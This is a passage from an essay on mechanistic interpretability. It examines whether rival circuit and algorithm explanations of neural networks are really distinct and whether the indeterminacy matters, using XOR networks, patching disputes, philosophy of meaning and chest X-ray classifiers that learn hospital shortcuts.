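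The algorithm-first results for this network are less dramatic. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a perfect match, with 12 mappings between them. All 12 put A ∧ B or its negation on the same neuron. Two of the formulas are:

¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B)

¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B))

De Morgan's law, a standard rule of logic, turns the first formula into the second. The first needs a neuron for "not both" and the second a neuron for "both", but the same neuron can serve for either if we swap 0 and 1, so the two formulas differ only in labelling. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and they check "at least one" twice. None of the four checks for A without B.

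The reported totals therefore exaggerate how many different algorithms the explanations describe. Méloux and colleagues call most of the rivals incompatible, but they count an explanation as different whenever it uses another formula or other neurons, and they don't report how many would remain after removing variants like these. The stricter test also leaves far fewer explanations. In one set of runs, the circuit-first search found an average of about 107,000 interpretations per network, while the algorithm-first search found only about 10 mappings, covering an average of 2.7 formulas. That is still more than one, and some of the remaining disagreements about where the computation happens may be real.

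### Choosing the simplest

Another response is to accept that several explanations fit and pick the simplest. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. This is plausible, but they don't say how many explanations tied for simplest, which would have been the most useful figure.

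In their list of 24 interpretations, number 1 is simpler than number 2 because its formula is shorter. But simplicity gives no reason to prefer number 1 to number 13, because both have the same formula and use the same circuit.

As with "green" and "grue", length also depends on the vocabulary. The list counts "implies" as a single gate, whereas the search over 56 formulas allowed only "and", "or" and "not". If XOR were a basic gate, the shortest formula would be "A XOR B", which is true but doesn't explain how the network computes XOR. Even when one explanation is clearly the shortest, a researcher needs some reason to think the network works that way, such as evidence that training tends to produce simple computations. Without such evidence, choosing the simplest explanation only breaks a tie, like choosing the shorter label for a neuron.

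### Larger networks

Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are toys, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger ones should explain why. One possible reason comes from their own results, where the counts fell when a network had several tasks. A classifier that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object may therefore have fewer alternative interpretations than a network that computes XOR. But it is also far larger, and the counts rose steeply with size. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger in such a classifier.

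*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for the same behaviour in large language models. A model's answer depends on a sum of contributions from its parts. As the model grows, the number of ways to choose some of these parts grows so quickly that different choices are bound to give nearly the same sum. If the answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference between sums doesn't change it. The paper proves that several circuits with little overlap can therefore reproduce the same behaviour. The proof shows only that such circuits exist, so researchers might not find them, and they might not suggest different algorithms.

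*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three language models with one to two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that requires getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the preference in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

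"These 12 neurons" is therefore not the only possible answer to which neurons matter. But Yavuz also found that the neurons' effects are mostly additive: a scaled sum of the individual effects accounted for 84 to 90% of the variation. That looks more like one total with spare contributions than like several algorithms. It would also fit an exploratory finding in the same data that separate subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and much rarer when it was high.

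Researchers still disagree about whether different circuits do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the inputs in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different structures but were functionally interchangeable, which supports the suspicion that many rival circuits are trivial variants. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis, and its circuits were not interchangeable. Because the two studies produced their circuits differently, neither study's result necessarily applies to the other's circuits.

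Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for circuits in two large image models, ViT-B and OpenCLIP, rather than in language models. For each class of object, they used photographs of it and copies in which software had erased it and filled in the background. They then removed connections one at a time, replacing the value each carried with the one from the erased copy, and kept only those needed to recognise the class. The resulting circuits largely preserved the models' performance and were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. Switching off certain circuits also made CLIP less prone to errors when misleading text was added to a picture.

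This does not replicate Méloux and colleagues' result. Listing every circuit in a model this large is infeasible, and a circuit that preserves the model's performance may not be the only one that does. A more direct test would collect several circuits for one class from the same photographs and check whether they respond the same way to new interventions.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

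Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable of an algorithm in a set of neurons. But a network may store a variable in a mixture of neurons, so researchers often apply an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-describes a layer's activations. They swap part of the new description and then convert everything back:

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) with the chosen part replaced)

A rotation is one such map. The definition of a match doesn't require φ to be so simple, however, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on φ, essentially any network matches any algorithm for its task. They assume that:

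- the possible inputs can be listed, as digital images can
- no two inputs give the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, each output is reachable from some activation
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets φ recover the network's input from the activations, and so compute the values the algorithm's variables would have. The third assumption ensures that, after the swap, some activation will produce whatever output the algorithm requires, and φ⁻¹ can supply that activation. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The second assumption is doubtful for an image classifier that sets negative totals to zero, because two photographs may well give the same activations in a late layer.

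The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. With a complex enough map, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that solves the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

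These maps had low IIA when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' own training. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input therefore rules out some spurious matches, although their maps often generalised to new examples of the same kind.

The choice of map determines what a match is worth:

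| Permitted map | What it assumes | What it buys | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so variables sit in neurons | Each variable has its own neurons | The match can easily fail, and it identifies particular neurons | Variables stored in mixtures of neurons |
| Rotation | Each variable has its own directions | It finds mixtures, and its accuracy rises as the network learns | Variables stored in curved or more complicated ways |
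| Any reversible map | Almost nothing about storage | It can find a variable however the network stores it | Little, but it also matches networks that have learned nothing |

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think the rotation results support the view that networks store variables along directions, because accuracy with these maps followed the language model's progress fairly closely, but they can't justify this formally. A rotation sometimes also matched an algorithm more accurately than the network performed the task, so even restricting the maps to rotations doesn't guarantee that the network carries out the matched computation. They recommend choosing the map case by case, so a researcher needs some independent evidence of how the network stores a variable before she can learn much from the match.

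### When two interpretations count as the same

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) responds to both results by comparing families of networks. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition gives a principled way to avoid counting trivial variants as separate interpretations.

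They also propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. A program makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. It makes this check once from each side, repeats the pair of checks *n* times, and counts the successes *s*:

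congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, each check should succeed about half the time, so *s*/*n* and the congruity are both near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, *s*/*n* is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each, so they knew which algorithm each network used. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of naming the recipient, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in each family.

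The definition gives sensible answers in easy cases when applied to rival interpretations of one network. The two formulas related by De Morgan's law are equivalent if researchers may swap 0 and 1 when they read a neuron. The two formulas at the start of this section are not equivalent if each variable must have its own neurons, since a network can have a neuron for "both" without having one for "A without B". But if we allow every reversible map, any network that implements one formula also implements the other under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, so the two formulas become equivalent. Sun and Toneva accept that equivalence depends on which maps are allowed and define it relative to a permitted class of maps, but their framework doesn't determine which class is right.

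In practice, the test also needs a list of components that don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this list from circuits earlier researchers had found. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, where 85 circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, a connection that one circuit leaves out may be essential to another.

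## Arguments that the indeterminacy is harmless

Even if two conflicting interpretations of a network fit equally well and no fact decides between them, this might not matter. People add up bills without settling what numbers are, and an engineer may be able to use a dog classifier without settling what its neurons stand for. At least four arguments support this view, but each depends on a premise that is true of only some rival interpretations.

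### A dilemma about predictions

The shortest argument is a dilemma. This version is a reconstruction rather than any one author's wording:

1. Two conflicting interpretations either differ in some prediction or differ in none.
2. If they differ in a prediction, evidence can decide between them.
3. If they differ in none, nothing practical depends on which one we choose.
4. So indeterminacy never causes a practical problem.

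The first premise holds as long as predictions include the results of interventions. This condition is needed because some of the rival readings of the XOR network agreed on every ordinary input and differed only when a researcher forced two neurons to 0.

The second premise ignores time. Suppose "floppy ear" and a rival reading predict different activations on one photograph in 100,000. If a researcher tests *n* photographs chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them separates the readings is

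1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

For 10,000 photographs, this is about 10%. She would need about 300,000 to reach 95%, and she may have to decide whether to release the classifier before then. A defender can reply that she needn't choose photographs at random. If she knows both readings, she can edit a photograph so that they differ on it, as with the basset hound given upright ears. That works only for rivals that someone has thought of. The defender can also reply that any harm from the delay is due to underdetermination, not indeterminacy.

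The third premise is more doubtful. The readings "floppy ear" and "photograph of a floppy ear" predict the same activation for every image, but they differ on which activations are mistakes. Suppose a company retrains any network in which a neuron makes mistakes more than 1% of the time. The two readings could give different error rates for the same activations, so the choice of reading could determine whether the company retrains the network.

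One reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Byrne quotes as claiming that a system believes something if, and only if, the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system. Rawling attributes a similar view to Davidson, for whom observable behaviour entirely determines meaning. If the same is true of neurons, then when two readings predict equally well, no fact makes one correct rather than the other. The company's policy then requires an error rate that doesn't exist, and the company should rewrite it in terms of wrong breed labels, which anyone can count.

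That may be good advice, but it doesn't make the third premise true, because it replaces a decision that depended on the neuron's content with one that doesn't. If the company keeps its old policy, the choice of interpretation still has consequences, even though no fact supports either choice.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson had a different reason for thinking some indeterminacy is harmless. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome, and another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome. The second interpreter also takes "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. As with the permuted names of the three dogs, every sentence keeps its truth value as long as each interpreter is consistent. Davidson compared this to choosing between temperature scales. Having two scales doesn't make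 anyone doubt that temperature is real, and he thought the same was true of meaning.

For the comparison to apply to a network, there must be a rule that converts each rival interpretation into the other, and the conversion must preserve everything that matters. With temperature, the rule is F = 1.8C + 32:

| | Cool day | Warm day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 86 |

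Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the order of the days from coolest to hottest. It also preserves ratios between temperature differences. On both scales, the rise from the cool day to the hot day is twice the rise from the cool day to the warm day (20/10 in Celsius and 36/18 in Fahrenheit). The conversion doesn't preserve ratios between the temperatures themselves. The warm day's temperature is twice the cool day's in Celsius (20/10) but only 1.36 times the cool day's in Fahrenheit (68/50), so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. For most purposes this doesn't matter. A thermostat set to 20°C turns on the heating at the same moment as one set to 68°F.

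Some rival interpretations of a network can be converted into each other by a simple rule. A rotation converts one description of a linear layer's activations into another, and swapping 0 and 1 converts one of the De Morgan formulas into the other. But no rule converts between the intermediate results of the two main methods for computing XOR. One method computes "at least one" and "both", and the other computes "A without B" and "B without A". The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same results on the first method but different results on the second, so the first method's results don't determine the second's. The reverse conversion also fails, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same results on the second method but different results on the first. A defender could appeal to a more complicated map that uses all of a layer's activations, as in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but that map would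 do the computation itself, unlike a change of scale.

Davidson's case of the speaker who calls emeralds "blue" differs from the choice of a temperature scale. Her sentence is true on one interpretation and false on the other, but which of two days is hotter does not depend on the scale. To keep the comparison, a defender could say that whether she is mistaken about emeralds depends on the interpretation, just as whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. There would then be no fact about whether the neuron's firing on an earless dog with tufted cheeks is a mistake in the dog classifier.

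That position is consistent, but temperature gives a reason for caution. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and its ratios have physical meaning. The warm day is 293.15/283.15 ≈ 1.04 times as hot as the cool one. Someone who knew only Celsius and Fahrenheit might have concluded that temperature ratios could never have physical meaning. Similarly, if two interpretations disagree about whether a neuron made a mistake, a better theory of content might show that one of them was right.

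### Several explanations of one network

Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to decompose a neural network depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception, and they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Philosophers call this explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often requires several models with different aims. Biologists, for example, study both how a nerve cell fires and how the ion channels inside it make it fire, without asking which of these is the true mechanism.

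Pluralists argue that the indeterminacy is harmless because an interpretation only has to serve its purpose, and several interpretations can do so. If both premises are true, researchers don't need to find the one true interpretation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would reject the first premise. They hold that a network has a single "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how its learned structures lead from input to output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account. They measure this by comparing the intermediate activations the explanation implies with the network's own at every layer, which can expose an explanation that predicts every output but describes the steps wrongly. But the comparison may not decide whether a neuron represents "floppy ear" or "flap of fur beside a face",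 because both interpretations could imply the same activation for every photograph. The network's steps could then be fully determinate even though the neuron's content was not.

The second premise is true in the biologists' case because the explanations are compatible. The same cell fires and has ion channels that open and close. Méloux and colleagues note that philosophers usually defend pluralism for explanations that have different goals or simplify in different ways. They call two explanations conflicting only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but differ in the algorithm or its location in the network. The tens of thousands of explanations they counted for one XOR network conflict in this sense, so the example of cells and ion channels is no reason to tolerate them. A pragmatist has to make the stronger claim that even conflicting explanations are harmless if each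 one predicts the network's behaviour and allows researchers to control it.

### The dispute over misleading interventions

A dispute about patching tests this stronger claim. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that copies its input, *x*. Its three hidden neurons have activations of *x*, 0 and *x*, which the network multiplies by 0, 2 and 1 and adds to get its output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 5.

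| What the researcher patches | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second neurons | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch moves the activations along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons. The increase in the second neuron then adds 4 to the output.

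Both patches make the network behave as if its input were 5. But in normal use the first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second neuron is always 0. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the result of the second patch an illusion. The patch activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, even though it seems to show where the network stores its input.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label. If we describe the first two neurons with rotated axes, the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. The disputed direction carries one copy of the input, another direction cancels it, and the third neuron carries a second copy. On this description, the patch changed a copy of the input that was already there. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this small network.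 The two complete descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, since a rotation converts one into the other. They conflict only if someone adds that the third neuron *alone* carries the input.

The dispute is harder to settle in a real model. GPT-2 can name the recipient in an unfinished sentence. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and then John, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues searched one of its layers for a direction that carries information about which name came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often the model then chose the wrong one. The last two rows are for a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to.

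| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, with a similar part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first row suggests that the layer does nothing useful for this task. The second suggests that it contains something relevant, but that another part of the layer normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation and that these interventions support conflicting interpretations. Researchers can't settle the matter with this evidence until they agree on which kind of intervention to trust. The second premise of the dilemma doesn't account for this possibility.

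Wu and colleagues got similar figures when they repeated the experiment, but they regarded a patch that changes about 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the preference score can be misleading, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with effects of this size could change the answer together.

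Wu and colleagues also object that the test in the third row can reject good directions. In the small network, when they remove the part of the third neuron's direction that can't affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens because they leave the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and at that length the output is 5 again. The disputed direction also gives 5, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output, and both patches reduce to it. So the test doesn't wrongly reject the third neuron, but it can't detect the alleged illusion in this network either.

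Makelov and colleagues think that the layer in GPT-2 probably plays no part in the task. They found similar directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is their most persuasive reason, because it shows that finding such a direction is little evidence that training put anything relevant there. Strong effects that cancel almost exactly also seem unlikely to be common. They also argue that nearly every such layer between two communicating parts of the model should contain a similar direction, and it would be surprising if all these layers were involved.

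Stating a research goal shows who can ignore the dispute, but it doesn't settle what a layer of the network does. Méloux and colleagues go further and say that the dispute disappears once researchers state their goals, because Wu and colleagues' method still allows prediction and control. Makelov and colleagues also studied edits that change a fact in a language model, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, by slightly altering one layer's weights. They argue that such an edit can work whether or not the layer stores the fact. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to give a different answer, but it does matter to someone who wants to know where the fact is stored, because a successful edit doesn't show that it is in that layer.

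### Two versions of mechanics

Physics provides a more respectable example of rival descriptions. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which they say posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, the Lagrangian version uses the position *x* and the velocity *v*:

*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*², with the rule d/d*t*(∂*L*/∂*v*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*

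The Hamiltonian version uses the position and the momentum *p*:

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*², with the rules d*x*/d*t* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −*kx*

Both give the equation of motion *ma* = −*kx*, where *a* is the acceleration. Physicists use whichever version makes a problem easier, and the choice doesn't affect how well a bridge is built.

But in the spring example, the rule *p* = *mv* converts any state in one version into a state in the other. Like Davidson's temperature scales, the example therefore gives a good reason not to worry about rotated descriptions of a linear layer. It has little bearing on the two methods for XOR, because no such rule converts the intermediate results of one into those of the other.

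### If human minds are indeterminate too

The last argument compares networks with people:

1. What people mean and believe is sometimes indeterminate.
2. People get on well enough anyway.
3. Networks don't differ from people in any way that matters here.
4. So indeterminacy in networks is no special cause for concern.

Davidson and Dennett would both accept the first premise. Nimtz notes that Quine and Davidson meant indeterminacy of reference to apply to all languages, including our own. *Measuring the Mental*, an article on the temperature comparison, describes Davidson as extending indeterminacy from language to all mental states. According to Byrne, an ideal interpreter in such a case should report that the person indeterminately believes something, and say the same about an exact physical copy. A researcher could likewise report that a neuron indeterminately represents a floppy ear.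 However, the premise depends on Quine's and Davidson's arguments, and someone who shares Lewis's confidence that enough constraints would leave only one interpretation will reject it.

The second premise is true, but the reasons for it may not apply to networks. People can ask each other what they mean, and they usually assume that the other person is rational and shares most of their beliefs. The article on the temperature comparison concludes that indeterminacy of meaning depends largely on indeterminacy about what is rational. If so, the human case is a poor guide to a dog classifier, since nobody interprets a neuron by assuming that it is rational. A language model can answer questions about itself, but researchers have to interpret those answers too.

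*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) gives some support to the third premise. It sets out four conditions for representation that apply to any system, whether a person, a fish or a computer. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables the system to behave reliably towards the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink its factory used as well as the city's streets, but it doesn't represent the ink, because a traveller uses only the information about the streets.

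These conditions apply to both networks and brains, but they may not rule out close rival interpretations in either. If floppy ears and flaps of fur always occur together in the photographs, the neuron's activation carries information about both and supports the same behaviour towards both. Yetman argues that some language models have representations, but leaves open whether they represent the world or only features of text. This puts those models on a par with brains in having representations, which is a weaker claim than that their representations are equally indeterminate.

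Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe and alter a neural network with a precision that other sciences usually lack. This precision should help them settle many cases of underdetermination, but not cases of indeterminacy.

The most important difference is that we get on with other people by interpreting them as whole people, and hardly anyone needs to know what a particular brain cell stands for. Someone who uses a dog classifier and checks its labels without ever looking inside is in a similar position, and can ignore indeterminacy in the neurons. But researchers look inside a network when a record of good behaviour isn't enough for them. The fact that we get on easily with other people doesn't show that these researchers can ignore the indeterminacy too.

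### Harmless relative to a decision

None of the four arguments shows that indeterminacy is always harmless, but each identifies cases in which a person can choose without settling which interpretation is right. We can define these cases directly. For each option *a* and each admissible interpretation *i*, add up the value of the possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

EVᵢ(*a*) = the sum, over outcomes *o*, of Pᵢ(*o*, if we choose *a*) × Vᵢ(*o*)

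An indeterminacy is harmless for a given decision if the same option has the highest expected value under every admissible interpretation of the network's internal states.

The definition requires the interpretations to agree on which option is best, but not on how good each option is. It doesn't average them by how likely each is to be right, because that probability would be meaningless if no fact makes any of them right. A researcher doesn't always have to check the interpretations one at a time. If thousands of them predict the same outputs, and only the outputs affect the value of a decision, they all support the same choice.

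Suppose a pet-adoption site has promised to correct mistakes inside its dog classifier. One neuron in the classifier fires on earless dogs with tufted cheeks, and retraining the network to prevent this would take 40 hours of staff time. If the neuron stands for a floppy ear, these activations are mistakes, and the site considers correcting them worth 15 hours. If it stands for a flap of fur, there is nothing to correct. Retraining has a net value of 15 − 40 = −25 hours under the first interpretation and −40 hours under the second. Leaving the network alone is better under both, so the indeterminacy is harmless for this decision.

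If the site instead values the correction at 60 hours, retraining is worth +20 under the first interpretation and still −40 under the second. The network and the two interpretations have not changed, but the interpretations now support different choices.

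## Practical problems that rival interpretations leave open

The pet site had to choose between two interpretations of a neuron that predicted the same activations. For a hospital that wants to use an image classifier, the problem is usually that two interpretations fit the network's past answers about equally well but predict different answers for the hospital's own patients. The hospital may have to decide whether to use the classifier before anyone has checked which predictions are right.

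### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and measured each network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

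A network trained on scans from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new scans from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, since the network scored 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

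Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. It scored 0.861. We can roughly reproduce this from their other figures. About 92% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the remaining scans came from the NIH. If ties between scans from the same hospital count as half, the rule's AUC is

0.92 × 0.80 + ½(0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

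A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from either hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token. The researchers divided 100 NIH scans into 49 regions each, and on average about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

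None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, since a network may contain information that it never uses. An experiment on the training data provides better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
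|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on scans from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did worse in Indiana than a network trained on balanced data. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the figures in its column are imprecise. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so moving a network doesn't always hurt its performance.

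DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. The researchers copied this design, with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the left-or-right marker, separates the two classes perfectly. Their networks did well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Spain.

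They also swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. On the negative X-ray, the marker from the positive one raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping a random patch of the same size had a greater effect only about four times in 1,000. The experiment used only one pair of images, but it directly tested what the network responds to. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", although one of them had reached several hospitals.

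### The same trouble in newer work

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH scans and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The networks still ranked scans fairly well, but the cut-off, the score above which a network reports a finding, no longer worked. One network detected 42.4% of scans that showed fluid in the lung tissue at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, even though its AUC for that finding at Stanford was 0.83. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed this problem. A hospital could reduce it by choosing a new cut-off from its own scans, without interpreting the network.

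Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, tried to find out which clue a network uses. They attached 17 probes at increasing depths to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical model, and recorded how confident each probe was. Earlier work with artificial clues had found that noise spread across the whole image affects the early layers, while a local clue, such as a red square, affects the later ones. When the probes were used to detect collapsed lungs in a Spanish collection, their confidence jumped in the early layers, which suggests that they were picking up noise from a particular make of scanner. But scans from one of the two manufacturers also have a local clue, an "R" in the corner, and only four of that manufacturer's test scans showed a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that their plots aren't enough to tell whether the clue was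 the noise or the "R".

These are all cases of underdetermination. A researcher could cover the "R", or add one scanner's noise to another scanner's images, and see what changes. Testing at a new hospital can also separate "detects pneumonia" from "recognises the hospital". DeGrave and colleagues warn that this won't always work, because some clues carry over. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a network that recognises men will do fairly well at both. The test needs new scans in which the clue is not linked to the disease, and someone has to think of the clue first. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, patient demographics and hospital workflows as sources of such shortcuts.

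### Deploying before the data arrive

In an example with invented numbers, hospital A uses a network to flag pneumonia, and researchers have two readings of it. The "shadow" reading is that the network flags scans showing a shadow on the lung, and the "scanner" reading is that it flags scans with the text a portable scanner prints in the corner. The sickest patients at hospital A stay in bed and have portable scans, so the readings predict the same answer on 980 of 1,000 scans, and both are correct on all of these. Each reading is also correct on 10 of the other 20 scans, for a total of 990. Hospital B uses portable scanners for many healthier patients too, and there the readings agree on only 600 of 1,000 scans.

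For simplicity, assume that a shadow always means pneumonia and that the correct reading holds without exception at hospital B. If the shadow reading is correct, the network will make no mistakes there. If the scanner reading is correct, it will make 400 mistakes per 1,000 scans, say 300 false alarms and 100 missed cases.

Using the network saves 5 minutes of staff time per scan, and each false alarm costs 10 minutes. Let *c* be the cost of a missed case, converted into minutes. If the scanner reading is right, using the network on 1,000 scans is worth

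5,000 − 300 × 10 − 100*c* = 2,000 − 100*c*

The size of *c* depends on how the hospital uses the network's answers. If the network only sets the order in which radiologists read the day's scans, a missed case waits a little longer, and *c* might be 10. If nobody reads the scans that the network clears, *c* might be 500.

| Use of the network | Value if the shadow reading is right | Value if the scanner reading is right |
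|---|---|---|
| Setting the order of the scans (*c* = 10) | +5,000 | +1,000 |
| Clearing scans that nobody then reads (*c* = 500) | +5,000 | −48,000 |

Not using the network has a value of zero. Hospital B should use the network to set the order under either interpretation, so it doesn't need to find out which is right. The interpretations start to support different choices when *c* rises above 20.

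One of these readings is closer to the truth than the other, so hospital B can sensibly give the scanner reading a probability, *p*. The average value of using the network to clear scans is then

5,000(1 − *p*) − 48,000*p* = 5,000 − 53,000*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below about 9.4%. But instead of guessing, hospital B can check ten of its own scans at random. The chance that the readings disagree on at least one of them is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. For ten more scans from hospital A, the chance is only 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If each check takes 10 minutes and *p* is 5%, deploying at once is worth 2,350 minutes on average, and checking first is worth about 4,650.

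The sensible policy is to test locally, so underdetermination becomes a practical problem when a hospital can't. A buyer may have to sign a contract before the vendor allows a trial. A regulator approves a network for hospitals whose scans the regulator will never see. In the first months of COVID-19, researchers had few positive scans from anywhere. In each case, someone has to choose using the evidence available, even if later data would settle the question.

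### Repairs that go wrong

An engineer who edits a network's internal states relies more on an interpretation of them than a hospital that only uses the network's outputs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on scans with drains and 0.770 on scans without. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relies on drains could miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

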